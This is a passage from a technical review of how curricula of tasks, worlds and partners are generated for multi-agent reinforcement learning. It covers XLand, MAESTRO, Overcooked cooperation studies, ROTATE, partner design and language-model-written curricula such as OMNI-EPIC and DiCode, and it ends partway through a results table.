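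The third game has a competitiveness of two thirds, although neither player has any reason to get in the other's way. The formula measures how often the players' rewards coincide, so it rates players with unrelated goals as partly competitive.

Games built at random are almost never fully competitive, so the program starts with a random game and edits its goals until the game is close to a target value. Stooke and colleagues prove that small edits have small effects. If an edit changes a goal's reward in a fraction d of the combinations, cooperativeness changes by at most d/(1 − κ), where κ is the fraction that rewards nobody, which the edit must not change. A designer could therefore move from shared goals to opposed ones in small steps. The proof covers the cooperativeness formula but not the best way to treat the other player.

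### Three filters for new tasks

Most tasks that the program proposes are too easy or too hard for the agent at its current stage. Before accepting one, the program has the agent play it ten times and compares the results with those of a control policy that acts at random. The task has to pass three filters:

1. The agent rarely scores high: Pr[R_agent > m_s] < m_solved.
2. The agent often beats the control by some margin: Pr[R_agent > R_control + m_>] > m_>cont.
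3. The control scores low on average: E[R_control] < m_cont.

Here R is the return from one game, from 0 to 900, and each m is an adjustable threshold. Suppose the thresholds require that the agent never score above 450, that it beat the control by more than 2 in all ten games, and that the control average less than 5. The table shows how four tasks with invented scores would fare.

| Agent's task | Agent's scores | Control's average | Decision |
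|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere beside the starting point | 850 to 890 | 3 | Rejected by filter 1 |
| Hold a sphere hidden behind a ramp | 20 to 300 | 0 | Accepted |
| Hold a sphere on a ledge it can't reach | 0 | 0 | Rejected by filter 2 |
| Stay out of sight of a co-player that wanders about | 300 to 440 | 250 | Rejected by filter 3 |

The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so the system trains a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. As in the Capture the Flag training, altered copies of stronger agents replace weaker ones, but here the alterations include the thresholds. One agent counts as stronger than another only if it does at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of normalised score. A normalised score is the agent's return divided by the best return that a mixture of reference agents can get. The 10th percentile is the score that the agent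 matches or beats on nine tenths of the tasks, so an agent can't make up for widespread failure by excelling at a few games.

### Five generations of agents

Training ran through five generations. The first had only two kinds of co-player, one that stood still and one that acted at random. The best agent from each generation joined the pool of co-players and became a teacher for the next generation. For their first four billion steps, the new agents learned partly by matching the teacher's choices of action, a technique called distillation.

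The first two generations used a reward called self reward-play. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that has stumbled on a rewarding arrangement has reason to leave everything alone. In self reward-play, it earns rewards by alternately making its goal true and false. The agents learned to change their surroundings, and after two generations they scored some reward in 91% of test tasks, a measure that Stooke and colleagues call participation. But their median normalised score was only 79%.

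The remaining generations used the ordinary reward. The final agent reached 95% participation, a median normalised score of 112% and a 10th percentile score of 82%. The median could exceed 100% because the reference agents for the test were fixed, and the final agent did better than the best mixture of them on more than half of the tasks.

The filters contributed a great deal to this. In a separate comparison, where each agent trained for 20 billion steps, removing only the dynamic choice of tasks cut the 10th percentile score by about 65%. Replacing the population-based tuning with a fixed set of thresholds for each agent cut the best agent's score by about 20%.

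Almost all the test tasks in which the agent never scored required it to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. One other was impossible because of a fault in the physics. Stooke and colleagues exclude these tasks because humans can't do them either without the co-player's cooperation, and conclude that the agent participated in every task a human could. This is a fair way to test the agent, but outside XLand people often get each other to hold things, usually by asking. XLand players can't speak; they can only move, look around, grab objects and use a gadget.

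### A drift towards competition

From the third generation on, the accepted tasks changed in ways that nobody had specified. Co-players became stronger, games became more competitive, goals offered fewer options, and more statements had to change before the agent could earn any reward. The program proposed games across the whole range of competitiveness, so these changes came from the filters and the agent's improving performance.

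The scoring rule probably contributed. In a fully competitive game, at most one player earns reward at each of the 900 steps, so two evenly matched players can average no more than 450 each, however skilled they become. Two skilled players with a shared goal could each earn close to 900. A filter that removes tasks with high scores will therefore tend to remove cooperative games first.

If so, the drift shows how a curriculum can become less social without anyone intending it. In Parten's nursery, by contrast, older children did more cooperative play. XLand's filters did not favor games that required players to work something out together, and a good partner made a game more likely to fail the first filter. Some of the drift may also be less hostile than it sounds, because the competitiveness score rises when players have unrelated goals. To encourage cooperation, a designer could reserve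 a share of training for cooperative games, or score those games against what two skilled players can achieve.

### How the agents treated each other

To study social behaviour, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent at intervals of ten billion training steps. They had every copy play itself and every other copy, for 169 match-ups per game. In hide-and-seek and a game called Chicken, each match-up used 1,000 worlds. A third game, which tested whether agents avoided conflict, used 1,000 rounds in a single world. The copies had not trained against each other.

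In hide-and-seek, which OpenAI had earlier used to train competing teams, copies of the agents from later in training were better at both hiding and seeking. Several times, hiders improved against the best seekers for a while before the seekers caught up. Hide-and-seek was not among the training games, so the agents must have learned these skills in other games, some of which rewarded them for seeing another player.

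In the conflict game, the first player had to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, and the second had to put the yellow one on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the first player could avoid conflict by taking the purple one without having to go any farther. Copies from later in training did this more often when playing against themselves, although their return did not rise on average. Early copies that kept going for the yellow sphere received lower returns as their opponents became better trained.

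Stooke and colleagues argue that the only reason to pick the purple sphere was to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but the agent could not see the other player's goal, and the peaceful choice was always purple. An agent that favoured purple spheres for some unrelated reason would have made the same choice. Swapping the colours, or removing the second player, would distinguish between the two explanations.

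In Chicken, each player can cooperate or try to dominate the other:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| First player dominates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player here should dominate only if the other cooperates, unlike the children in the earlier toy example, who always did better by grabbing. In the XLand version, the cooperative option requires the other player to see a yellow pyramid, while the dominating options require the player to see it when the other does not. All the options also require certain objects to be in or out of each other's line of sight. As training went on, copies of the agent cooperated more when playing against themselves and dominated more when playing against very early copies. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a weak partner because it needs two capable players.

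The behaviour may have a simpler explanation. An early copy that wanders about will often fail to look at the pyramid, which leaves the dominating options available to the stronger player even if it has formed no view of its partner. The stronger player also had little to gain by dominating. The 2 in the table counts the ways of earning the reward, which is never more than 1 per step, so a dominating player could earn it more easily but did not earn more at each step. The result is evidence that trained agents can settle into compatible behaviour with a partner like themselves, but it is much less informative about whether they would give something up to do so.

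A hand-written version of rock-paper-scissors tested whether the agent would respond to a co-player's strategy. Purple spheres beat yellow, yellow beat black, and black beat purple, and the co-player always tried to hold the yellow one. The best fourth-generation agent picked up a sphere more or less at random. The fifth-generation agent noticed the co-player holding the yellow sphere, stole it, and held on to it while the co-player tried to get it back. This was a good way to earn reward, but neither agent deliberately looked for the purple sphere, which would have countered the co-player's strategy without a fight.

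Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 tasks by hand, and the agent never scored in six of them. Three of the six were the tasks in which it had to get another player to a particular place. In one, the co-player followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk to the right floor and wait. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind. The agent could not see the co-player's goal, so it had to find out what the co-player would do by trying things, and it never did.

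Yet the agent did experiment with objects. In another task, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both of the others but those two were not near each other. It reshuffled them for about 50 seconds until it found an arrangement that worked, then left them alone. Training had apparently taught it to experiment with cubes but not with other players. The second filter would help this difference persist, because it rejects any task in which the agent never does better than chance, and leading a follower was one of those.

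After a further 100 million steps of training on the easier version of the following task, which took about 30 minutes, the agent learned to lead its companion to the floor. The network could therefore learn the behaviour, but five generations of generated games had not rewarded it enough for the agent to learn it.

### What the goals can and cannot express

XLand's goals can describe some social situations. A player may want to stay hidden, keep a rival away from an object, or have another player see something. Two players may want the same arrangement, or want the same ball at opposite ends of the room. But each goal describes only where things are at one moment, so it can't express many of the disputes that arise between siblings.

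Among other things, XLand's goals leave out shared history. If the goal is to hold the purple sphere, the agent earns the same reward whether its co-player handed the sphere over or the agent snatched it. That difference may be all the three-year-old and her brother are quarrelling about. Promises raise the same problem, because whether somebody has kept one depends on what was said earlier as well as on where the toys are now.

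Goals also can't refer to beliefs. A goal can require that the other player not see a cube, but not that the other player wrongly think the cube is still behind the wall. Goals can't pick out a particular co-player either, because their vocabulary has only "me" and "opponent". In a three-player game, a statement about the opponent is true if it holds for either co-player, so the agent can't have the goal of standing near the one who helped it.

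Although XLand's goals specify only what agents are rewarded for, social behaviour could in principle develop as a means to that reward. Children learn to guess what others believe because it is useful, even though nobody rewards them for each correct guess. An agent might likewise learn to track what a co-player has seen because this helps it get the sphere. The games last long enough for one player to respond to what another has done. But agents would also need games in which understanding a co-player helps them earn reward, and the failure with the follower suggests that XLand's games mostly did not meet this condition.

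Stooke and colleagues say the system could easily include more relations. A program could detect that one player had handed an object to another, and a designer could make that part of a goal, but detecting whether a player feels cheated would be much harder.

### AdA and a second XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, introduced XLand 2.0, which extends the environment with production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube. The program can hide some or all of a rule from the players, who then have to discover it by experiment. These additions give more than 10^40 possible tasks.

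The agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times in a row. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets. AdA's network does not change between trials, but its memory carries over, so if it tries a combination of objects in the first trial and it fails, it can avoid that combination in the second. Its memory clears only after the last trial. During training, each series had one to six trials.

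AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of new single-player tasks. On 30 hand-written single-player tasks, AdA and human players improved over repeated trials at about the same rate, although the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, which is very rare in XLand.

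The team compared two ways of choosing training tasks: a version of XLand's filters and a version of prioritized level replay, which favours tasks with high estimated regret. Both did much better than random selection, and level replay did best, especially when the agent had many trials. With either method, the tasks became more complex as AdA improved. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also worked better than training on 200 million.

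A separate AdA agent trained on a mixture of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. Earlier versions of the agent, selected by level replay, served as co-players. Given several trials at a new task, two copies of this agent first explored, sometimes together and sometimes apart. Once they found a solution, they divided the work and shortened their routes, for instance in a task that involved passing objects over a wall. On tasks that a single player could solve, two copies did much better than one copy with a partner that acted randomly.

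That comparison shows the value of a competent partner, but the partner was always another copy of AdA. The comparison therefore does not measure how well AdA would divide work with a capable but unfamiliar partner. The players' goals also never conflicted, since any state that rewarded one rewarded both.

AdA's memory is still an important step towards the recurring encounters of childhood, because AdA can use what its partner did in one trial to decide what to do in the next. But holding a grudge, or returning a favour when that requires a sacrifice, takes both memory and conflicting interests. Agents in the first XLand had conflicting interests but no memory of past games, and AdA's two-player training had no conflicting interests.

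### Cheaper versions

XLand takes a great deal of computing. Each agent in the 2021 experiments used eight of Google's TPU chips and processed about 50,000 observations a second. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source alternative that replaces the 3D world with a simple grid. It includes millions of ready-made tasks of varying difficulty, and its basic agents can train at millions of steps per second. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because a step in a grid world is much simpler than one in a 3D world. Still, researchers with modest budgets can now study agents that adapt within a task, as AdA does.

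XLand-MiniGrid, like the later Kinetix, measures how well an agent handles unfamiliar physical tasks. DeepMind studied unfamiliar co-players with mixed interests separately in Melting Pot, a set of games with hand-designed situations.

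## The view that partners must be generated together with worlds

XLand's program put worlds, games and co-players together, but it accepted or rejected tasks with hand-designed filters. Other researchers want a program to search directly for the combinations of world and partner that give the learner the most trouble. They reason that a co-player's strengths show only in some worlds. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an empty arena, which may be hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, because there is nothing to hide behind. Winding hallways may be harder against a defensive opponent.

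### Picking the hardest pair

A teacher program that chooses worlds and co-players separately can miss the hardest combination. Samvelyan and colleagues show this with an invented example of a student's regret against three co-players in four worlds.

| Co-player | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
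| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The student's regret is higher against A in World 1 (0.6) than against C in World 3 (0.4), even though World 3 has the highest average regret of the worlds and C has the highest of the co-players. Neither A nor World 1 looks especially hard on average.

The multi-agent form of the environment-design problem therefore treats the other players as part of what the teacher chooses. If θ stands for the settings of a level, π_{-i} for the co-players' policies and V for agent i's expected return, the aim is a policy

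π_i ∈ argmin_{π_i} max_{θ, π_{-i}} [V^θ(π*, π_{-i}) − V^θ(π_i, π_{-i})],

where π* is the best policy for that level with those co-players. With no co-players, this becomes the single-agent problem that Dennis and colleagues studied. The definition allows for shared, opposed or mixed interests, but MAESTRO itself deals only with contests between two players.

MAESTRO trains one student. From time to time, the program saves a frozen copy of the student and adds it to a population of co-players. Each co-player has its own store of levels on which the student did badly against it. An episode then goes as follows:

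1. The program picks a co-player, usually the one whose store holds the level with the highest estimated regret.
2. It decides at random whether to replay a level from that store or to try a newly generated one.
3. As in the later version of level replay, the student learns only on replayed levels. A new level goes into the store if the student's estimated regret on it is high enough.

Every co-player has at least a small chance of being selected. With N co-players, the hardest is selected with probability (N − λ(N−1))/N and each of the others with probability λ/N. If there are five co-players and λ is 0.2, the hardest plays in 84% of episodes and each of the others in 4%.

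Frozen copies keep the opponent in each stored game fixed. In ordinary self-play, the opponent would change along with the student, so a stored regret would soon be out of date. Playing old opponents again also helps prevent strategies from cycling, as they can in rock-paper-scissors.

If training reaches equilibrium, the student is guaranteed to play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a narrower guarantee than in the single-agent case. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response on average over whatever that player doesn't know. Here the opponent knows the level's settings and the student does not, and the levels come from a distribution that maximises regret. If the student can see everything, it plays a Nash equilibrium on each of those levels. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which training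 would converge.

The researchers tested MAESTRO in two games. In a version of the laser tag game that Lanctot and colleagues used, the first agent to hit the other earns 1 point and the other loses 1. In a car race on a generated track, the first driver to reach each section earns twice as much as the second. Both drivers earn something, so the race isn't strictly zero-sum. The researchers compared MAESTRO with methods that combined two ways of choosing levels, at random or by level replay, with three ways of choosing opponents from current or past copies of the agent.

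MAESTRO's students did best against the other methods' agents on 13 laser-tag levels designed by people and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. They also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the test level or track. The joint curriculum therefore improved performance in unfamiliar environments against unfamiliar opponents.

As training went on, the laser-tag levels gained more walls, and at first they also grew larger. Once stronger opponents had joined the population, large mazes gave less regret, and the program began to favour small, crowded levels where the players met sooner and more often. In this case, selecting by regret led to more interaction between players because the opponents had become a large part of the difficulty.

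Both games are competitive. The opponents are earlier versions of the student, trained to win the same game, so the student never has to infer another agent's goal. Samvelyan and colleagues name cooperative and mixed games as future work.

### When two copies agree too easily

In a contest, self-play keeps producing new situations because the opponent keeps finding weaknesses. In cooperation, once two copies of an agent have found an arrangement that works, neither has a reason to try another, and either can fail when paired with a stranger who uses a different one.

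*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small game. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid, with one green square above them and one below, and earn reward while they stand on different green squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair the reverse. If the red agent from the first pair is paired with the blue agent from the second, both go up.

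The usual remedy is to vary the partners. In fictitious co-play, an agent trains with a population of separately trained partners, saved at different levels of skill, and so learns to go down when its partner goes up. Jha and colleagues instead trained one policy with a copy of itself and varied the world, moving the green squares and starting positions in every episode. They call this cross-environment cooperation.

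They then paired agents from separate training runs on the original grid, which the cross-environment agents had never seen. The cross-environment agents had a normalised score of 0.931, where perfect adaptation to the partner would have scored 0.955. Agents trained by fictitious co-play did worse, even though they had trained on that grid, and they failed when the squares moved.

Surprisingly, changing the layout of the environment helps an agent work with new partners. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent which always trains in one layout learns a sequence of movements, such as going to the third square from the left. When the layout keeps changing, these sequences stop working and the agent has to learn how the task is organised. This makes it easier to work with a partner who learned the same task elsewhere.

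### One pair of cooks in very many kitchens

Most research on cooperating with strangers uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. In the version described in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup served. In some of the five standard kitchens, the cooks must squeeze past each other, and in Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so they have to pass things across it.

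Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 different kitchens. It keeps only the walls of a standard kitchen, then puts at least one pot, onion pile, plate pile and serving point where a cook can reach them. It then adds more of each, places the cooks, and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program rejects any kitchen whose objects match a test kitchen. It does not score the rest, so they come up at random regardless of how well the agents are doing.

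The experiment compared training one pair in many kitchens with training with many partners in one kitchen. Each method trained for three billion steps. The baselines included fictitious co-play and E3T, which makes the training partner act randomly some of the time and uses a network to predict what the partner will do.

When agents from separate training runs cooked together in the standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents outscored both comparison groups, which had trained in those kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, both comparison groups scored zero, while the cross-environment agents did far better. Extra training in one standard kitchen made the cross-environment agents better in that kitchen but worse in new ones.

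Varying both partners and kitchens worked worse than varying kitchens alone, contrary to what one would expect if the two must go together. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to the varied kitchens, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They think the random partner added noise, and that the combination would need a larger network and longer training. Their result shows that more variety can overwhelm a learner, but it does not refute the case for joint curricula, since nothing matched the partners to the kitchens.

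Eighty people then played with the agents online, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher with human partners than the fictitious co-play agents did, but lower than the E3T agents. People still rated the cross-environment agents the best to work with, the most adaptable and the least frustrating. These agents bumped into people less often than the others did.

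An earlier study, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), also varied both levels and partners. Each episode used a sampled level and a group of agents drawn from a population. Jha and colleagues report that varying the levels helped agents collaborate on new ones, but that the study did not test the agents with people.

### A harder test of the same idea

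In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object that cross-environment training starts with variations on the test kitchens, which gives the agents some knowledge of the test. Their benchmark does not give agents this advantage. A teacher program builds each kitchen from scratch, placing walls, cooks, pots and other objects one at a time. Simpler methods place the objects at random or edit kitchens that have already proved useful. The scores used to select kitchens come from earlier work on mazes and are mostly estimates of regret.

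The benchmark tests agents with copies of themselves, with separately trained agents of the same kind, and with populations of weak, middling and strong partners. A kitchen counts as solved if the pair delivers at least two soups. The methods produced only a small gain. Only PAIRED, the method with a second student, produced agents that could cope with new kitchens and new partners, and then only partly and with one type of neural network.

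Some of this failure was due to the kitchen layouts, which can prevent agents from cooking before they have much opportunity to misunderstand a partner. Even late in training, no method could guarantee a kitchen in which it was possible to make soup, a weakness that Jha and colleagues also criticise. Poor performance was correlated with the spacing of objects and the complexity of the routes between them.

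Unlike the other generator, the cross-environment program guarantees solvable kitchens and reuses the walls of the test kitchens. An experiment with solvable kitchens and unfamiliar walls would show which difference accounts for the program's success.

### Partners who are difficult but not impossible

A program can also generate the partner. Researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for joining a team without any prior coordination, and Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, treat it as a game between a learner and a program that invents teammates. Each new teammate π_p trains to maximise the learner's cooperative regret,

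CR = V(π_p, BR(π_p)) − V(π_p, π_learner),

where V is the team's return and BR(π_p) is the teammate's best possible partner. High regret means that somebody could work well with this teammate but the learner can't yet. The program adds each new teammate to a store, and the learner then trains with all the stored teammates equally often.

Generating teammates only to maximize a learner's regret can produce teammates that are bad to learn from. For example, a robot chef might cook well until its partner comes too close, then stop for the rest of the game. Its ideal partner keeps clear, so together they score highly. A learner that steps too close once scores nothing more, so its regret is high, but it can't learn how to do better because no partner could rescue the meal from that point. Wang and colleagues say that a training goal that rewards the teammate for this behavior gives it an incentive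 to "sabotage".

ROTATE removes the incentive by also rewarding the teammate for what its best partner could still achieve from each situation, including those the learner has got them into. Two weights set the size of this reward. If they add up to Λ, the average return that the best partner could still get is at least

Λ/(Λ+2) · R_max + 2/(Λ+2) · R_min.

Here R_max is the highest return that any teammate could achieve with its best partner, and R_min is the lowest that any could achieve with the learner, each averaged over the situations reached in training. With Λ at 2, the guarantee is halfway between them. The resulting partner may stick to its own way of playing, but it doesn't sabotage the game after the first mistake.

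A five-step game tested whether this worked. Two players earned a point for making the same choice, but either could end the game at a loss to both. Teammates trained on ordinary regret almost always chose to end it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never ended it.

The full tests used the five standard kitchens and a game in which two agents gather apples. In each, the learner met between 9 and 13 unfamiliar teammates, some of them hand-written. ROTATE had the highest average return in all six tasks except a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. Making teammates more helpful improved the learner's results with strangers in the apple game, but in the kitchen called Counter Circuit a moderate amount of helpfulness was best.

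Some regret will remain no matter how the learner trains. Suppose two people must each grab one of two toys at the same instant, and succeed only if they take different ones. No policy can always succeed with both a stranger who always takes the first toy and one who always takes the second. Siblings have an advantage because they already know which toy the other takes.

### Partners built from the learner itself

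ROTATE trains each teammate and its best partner from scratch, which takes a lot of computing. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid this by making partners from the learner's current policy. Each partner follows the policy

π_p = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_learner,

with ε chosen at random between 0 and 1. At 0 the partner is a copy of the learner, and at 1 it acts entirely at random. The random part may also favour certain actions, such as standing still, as people in these kitchens often do.

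The program has the learner play several games with each candidate partner and keeps the partners with whom the learner's returns vary most. If the learner earns either 0 or R_max in each game, this variance is R_max² times the learnability score p(1 − p). Early in training, the program tends to pick competent partners, who help the learner understand the task. Later it can pick less reliable ones.

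The table shows average returns with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 45.2 |
| E3T | 76.8 |
| Partner design without favoured actions | 85.6 |
| Partner design without selection by variance | 90.0 |
| Full partner design | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement over E3T came from varying the partners. Selecting them by variance added only 4.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either result (8.1 with selection and 11.0 without). In Forced Coordination, fictitious co-play did slightly better than the full method. Human players found the agents from partner design more adaptive and less frustrating than the alternatives, and scored higher with them.

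A joint version generates a kitchen along with each partner and scores the pair by the variance of returns divided by the square of the average return, because some kitchens allow far more soup than others. Suppose returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 20 in one kitchen, and 20 with a standard deviation of 10 in another. The first has the higher variance (400 against 100), but the second has the higher joint score (0.25 against 0.04). Of the methods described here, the joint version comes closest to a cooperative MAESTRO. In the version presented at a machine-learning conference, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) add the apple game and report strong results both there and in the generalisation challenge.

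In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) adjust how often the learner meets each existing partner to find the mix that is worst for it, rather than generating new partners. On cooking tasks from Melting Pot, their agents were more robust than those trained by self-play, fictitious play or best-response learning.

All of these cooperative methods give the partners a shared reward, while MAESTRO's players have opposed or nearly opposed interests. The evidence therefore leaves out cases where interests are partly shared, which include most family disputes. Applying regret to those cases would not be straightforward. In the earlier toy example, a child who shares with a sibling who always shares has a regret of 1, so a program that trains her to reduce regret against that sibling will teach her to grab. To make sharing the better policy, the program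 would have to generate siblings who remember whether she shared and respond accordingly.

### A social skill, or a habit of keeping out of the way?

People found the cross-environment agents pleasant to cook with, perhaps partly because the agents moved out of their way. Jha and colleagues noticed this behavior and suggest that the agents learned to avoid collisions as a general norm because it helps in a wide range of kitchens. They add that yielding can lower the score when the human has a poor plan, which may explain why people preferred these agents to E3T even though E3T scored higher.

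Stepping aside is useful, and children have to learn it too. But it suits almost any partner, so an agent could do it without knowing anything about that partner. It is also a norm only in a weak sense, because nobody in the kitchen objects when a cook breaks it. Some evidence suggests that agents learned more than a fixed habit. In the game with the green squares, agents without memory never earned a positive reward, so successful agents were probably using what had already happened in the game, which may have included the partner's moves.

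*OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the standard kitchens do not meaningfully test coordination with strangers. Agents trained by self-play fail with new partners largely because those partners lead them into situations they have never seen, such as an onion left on an unusual counter. Adding such situations to training was enough for independently trained agents to cooperate. If this explanation is right, varied kitchens and partly random partners may help mainly by preparing the agent for more situations. The paper proposes new kitchens in which the cooks have different information, so one may need to find out what the other knows.

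This criticism applies most strongly to unsupervised partner design, whose partners differ in reliability and favourite actions but not in their goals. It applies less to ROTATE, because its teammates follow conventions that the learner has to discover. Recent tests address the same concern. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) warns that standard tests can confuse coordination with other difficulties. Its own test uses a kitchen where the recipes change and neither cook can see everything. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) looks for models of the partner inside agents that have memory but no component built for partner modelling. The condition in its title suggests why an agent in an easy kitchen might never form such a model.

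An experimenter could distinguish skill at adapting to a partner from a habit of keeping out of the way by pairing an agent with each of two equally able people, one who likes to take charge and one who waits for instructions. Keeping out of the way would please the first person, but the second would do nothing and the pot would stay empty.

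## The view that language models should write the social situations

In all the methods described so far, people decided beforehand how the worlds, goals and partners could vary. To test a cook with a partner who likes to take charge, for example, someone has to think of such a partner and program it. Some researchers would hand much of this work to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Its training text includes many descriptions of people bargaining, sulking, keeping secrets and reconciling. On this view, the model can draw on these descriptions to write social situations or choose among existing ones, and will find meaningful situations far more often than random variation does.

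There is good evidence that random variation seldom produces stories in which characters' beliefs differ. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, generated 1,000 random story outlines in which two to four people enter rooms, leave them and move objects. In at least 78% of the stories, everyone ended up with the same beliefs, so a reader could answer every question about a character's beliefs without considering which character it was about. With two people and two moves, the figure was 87%.

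### Inventing tasks

A teacher program that selects tasks only by difficulty has a related weakness. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, point out that a robot could go on learning to kick a ball into a goal at slightly different positions without learning anything worthwhile. Because formulas for what makes a task interesting have tended to go wrong, they ask a language model instead. Their system repeats five steps:

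1. **Propose a task.** The program picks a task from an archive and shows the model the most similar ones, including some the robot failed. The model describes a new task in ordinary language.
2. **Write the code.** The model writes a program that builds the world, moves its parts, gives rewards and ends the attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
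3. **Judge the task.** A model compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't new and worthwhile.
4. **Train the robot.** The robot learns by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. **Store the result.** A separate piece of model-written code checks whether the robot succeeded. Solved tasks go into the archive. If the robot failed, the model revises the task a limited number of times before the program files it as a failure.

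In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot crossed that too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model left the pushing out of later platform tasks. The robot completed 16 tasks in this run and failed six. In longer runs, where the researchers skipped the training and assumed that every task was solvable, removing either the archive or the request for interesting tasks made the tasks much less varied.

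None of these tasks was social. The learner was a simulated R2D2 robot that could move, turn and jump. Faldor and colleagues say their method could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. For a social task, though, the model would also have to write a partner for the learner.

### Writing levels to suit the learner

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model to help an agent master Craftax, a difficult game in which the agent must survive, gather resources, make tools and fight its way down through a series of floors. Each level in their system, DiCode, is a short program that sets what the world contains, what the agent carries, how fighting works and what counts as success.

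DiCode derives new levels from old ones. A level can be a parent if the agent solves it at least half the time and solves any levels already derived from it less than a quarter of the time. Among these candidates, the program favours those with high learnability, meaning those the agent solves closest to half the time. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates at various skills, then writes a new level.

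For example, one early level gave the agent workstations and plentiful resources so that it could practise making iron armour. Once the agent was doing well, the model wrote a version without this help and with a broader goal. This resembles the tutor with the wooden blocks more than the SocialAI School did, because the model reduces the help in response to what the learner can do.

After two billion steps of training, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 in 1,024 unfamiliar worlds, against 41.59 for the best alternative, which was ordinary training without a curriculum. The differences were larger for some individual achievements:

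| Achievement | DiCode | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The comparison also included level replay, Sampling for Learnability and random selection. These methods could choose only among terrain layouts, while DiCode could also change the rules and the agent's starting equipment. That freedom accounts for much of DiCode's advantage, since the average return fell to 42.82 when the model could set only the goal of each level.

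Information about the learner mattered even more. When the model wasn't given the parent level or the agent's results, its levels produced a return of 41.12, about the same as having no curriculum. So the model's general knowledge of the game wasn't enough to teach an agent to play it, and there is little reason to expect general knowledge of family life to be enough either.

These tasks are about survival, crafting and combat, and the agent doesn't need to consider what other characters, such as gnomes, want. A teacher that wrote social levels could also choose badly if it relied on learnability. Mitsides and colleagues warn that the success rate on a level decided by chance may stay near one half forever, so the program keeps selecting that level. By this measure, a playmate who shares or refuses at random would seem ideal to learn from, although nobody could learn how to deal with him.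 They suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing.

### Choosing tasks by watching the agents

A success rate may not show how close a group came to succeeding, so Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) also use video of the agents in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*. Their agents train in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learners fights troops controlled by the game. After each round of training, a small video-language model receives a recorded match, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends what the team should practise next. A matching program then selects the closest available task, so the model doesn't write the task itself. The available tasks combine 12 troop line-ups with different difficulty settings.

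In one recorded match, the team outnumbered the last enemy fighter but then panicked, as Pantè and colleagues put it, and lost. Its win rate was 0%, the same as for a team that never came close to winning. The model recommended more practice on the same task, and the team went on to win about 80% of its matches.

Each curriculum had 16 tasks. The researchers then trained the agents further on each of three line-ups that no curriculum had included. (Marines, Stalkers and Zealots are types of troop.) The table shows the final win rates.

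| Training method | 10 Marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
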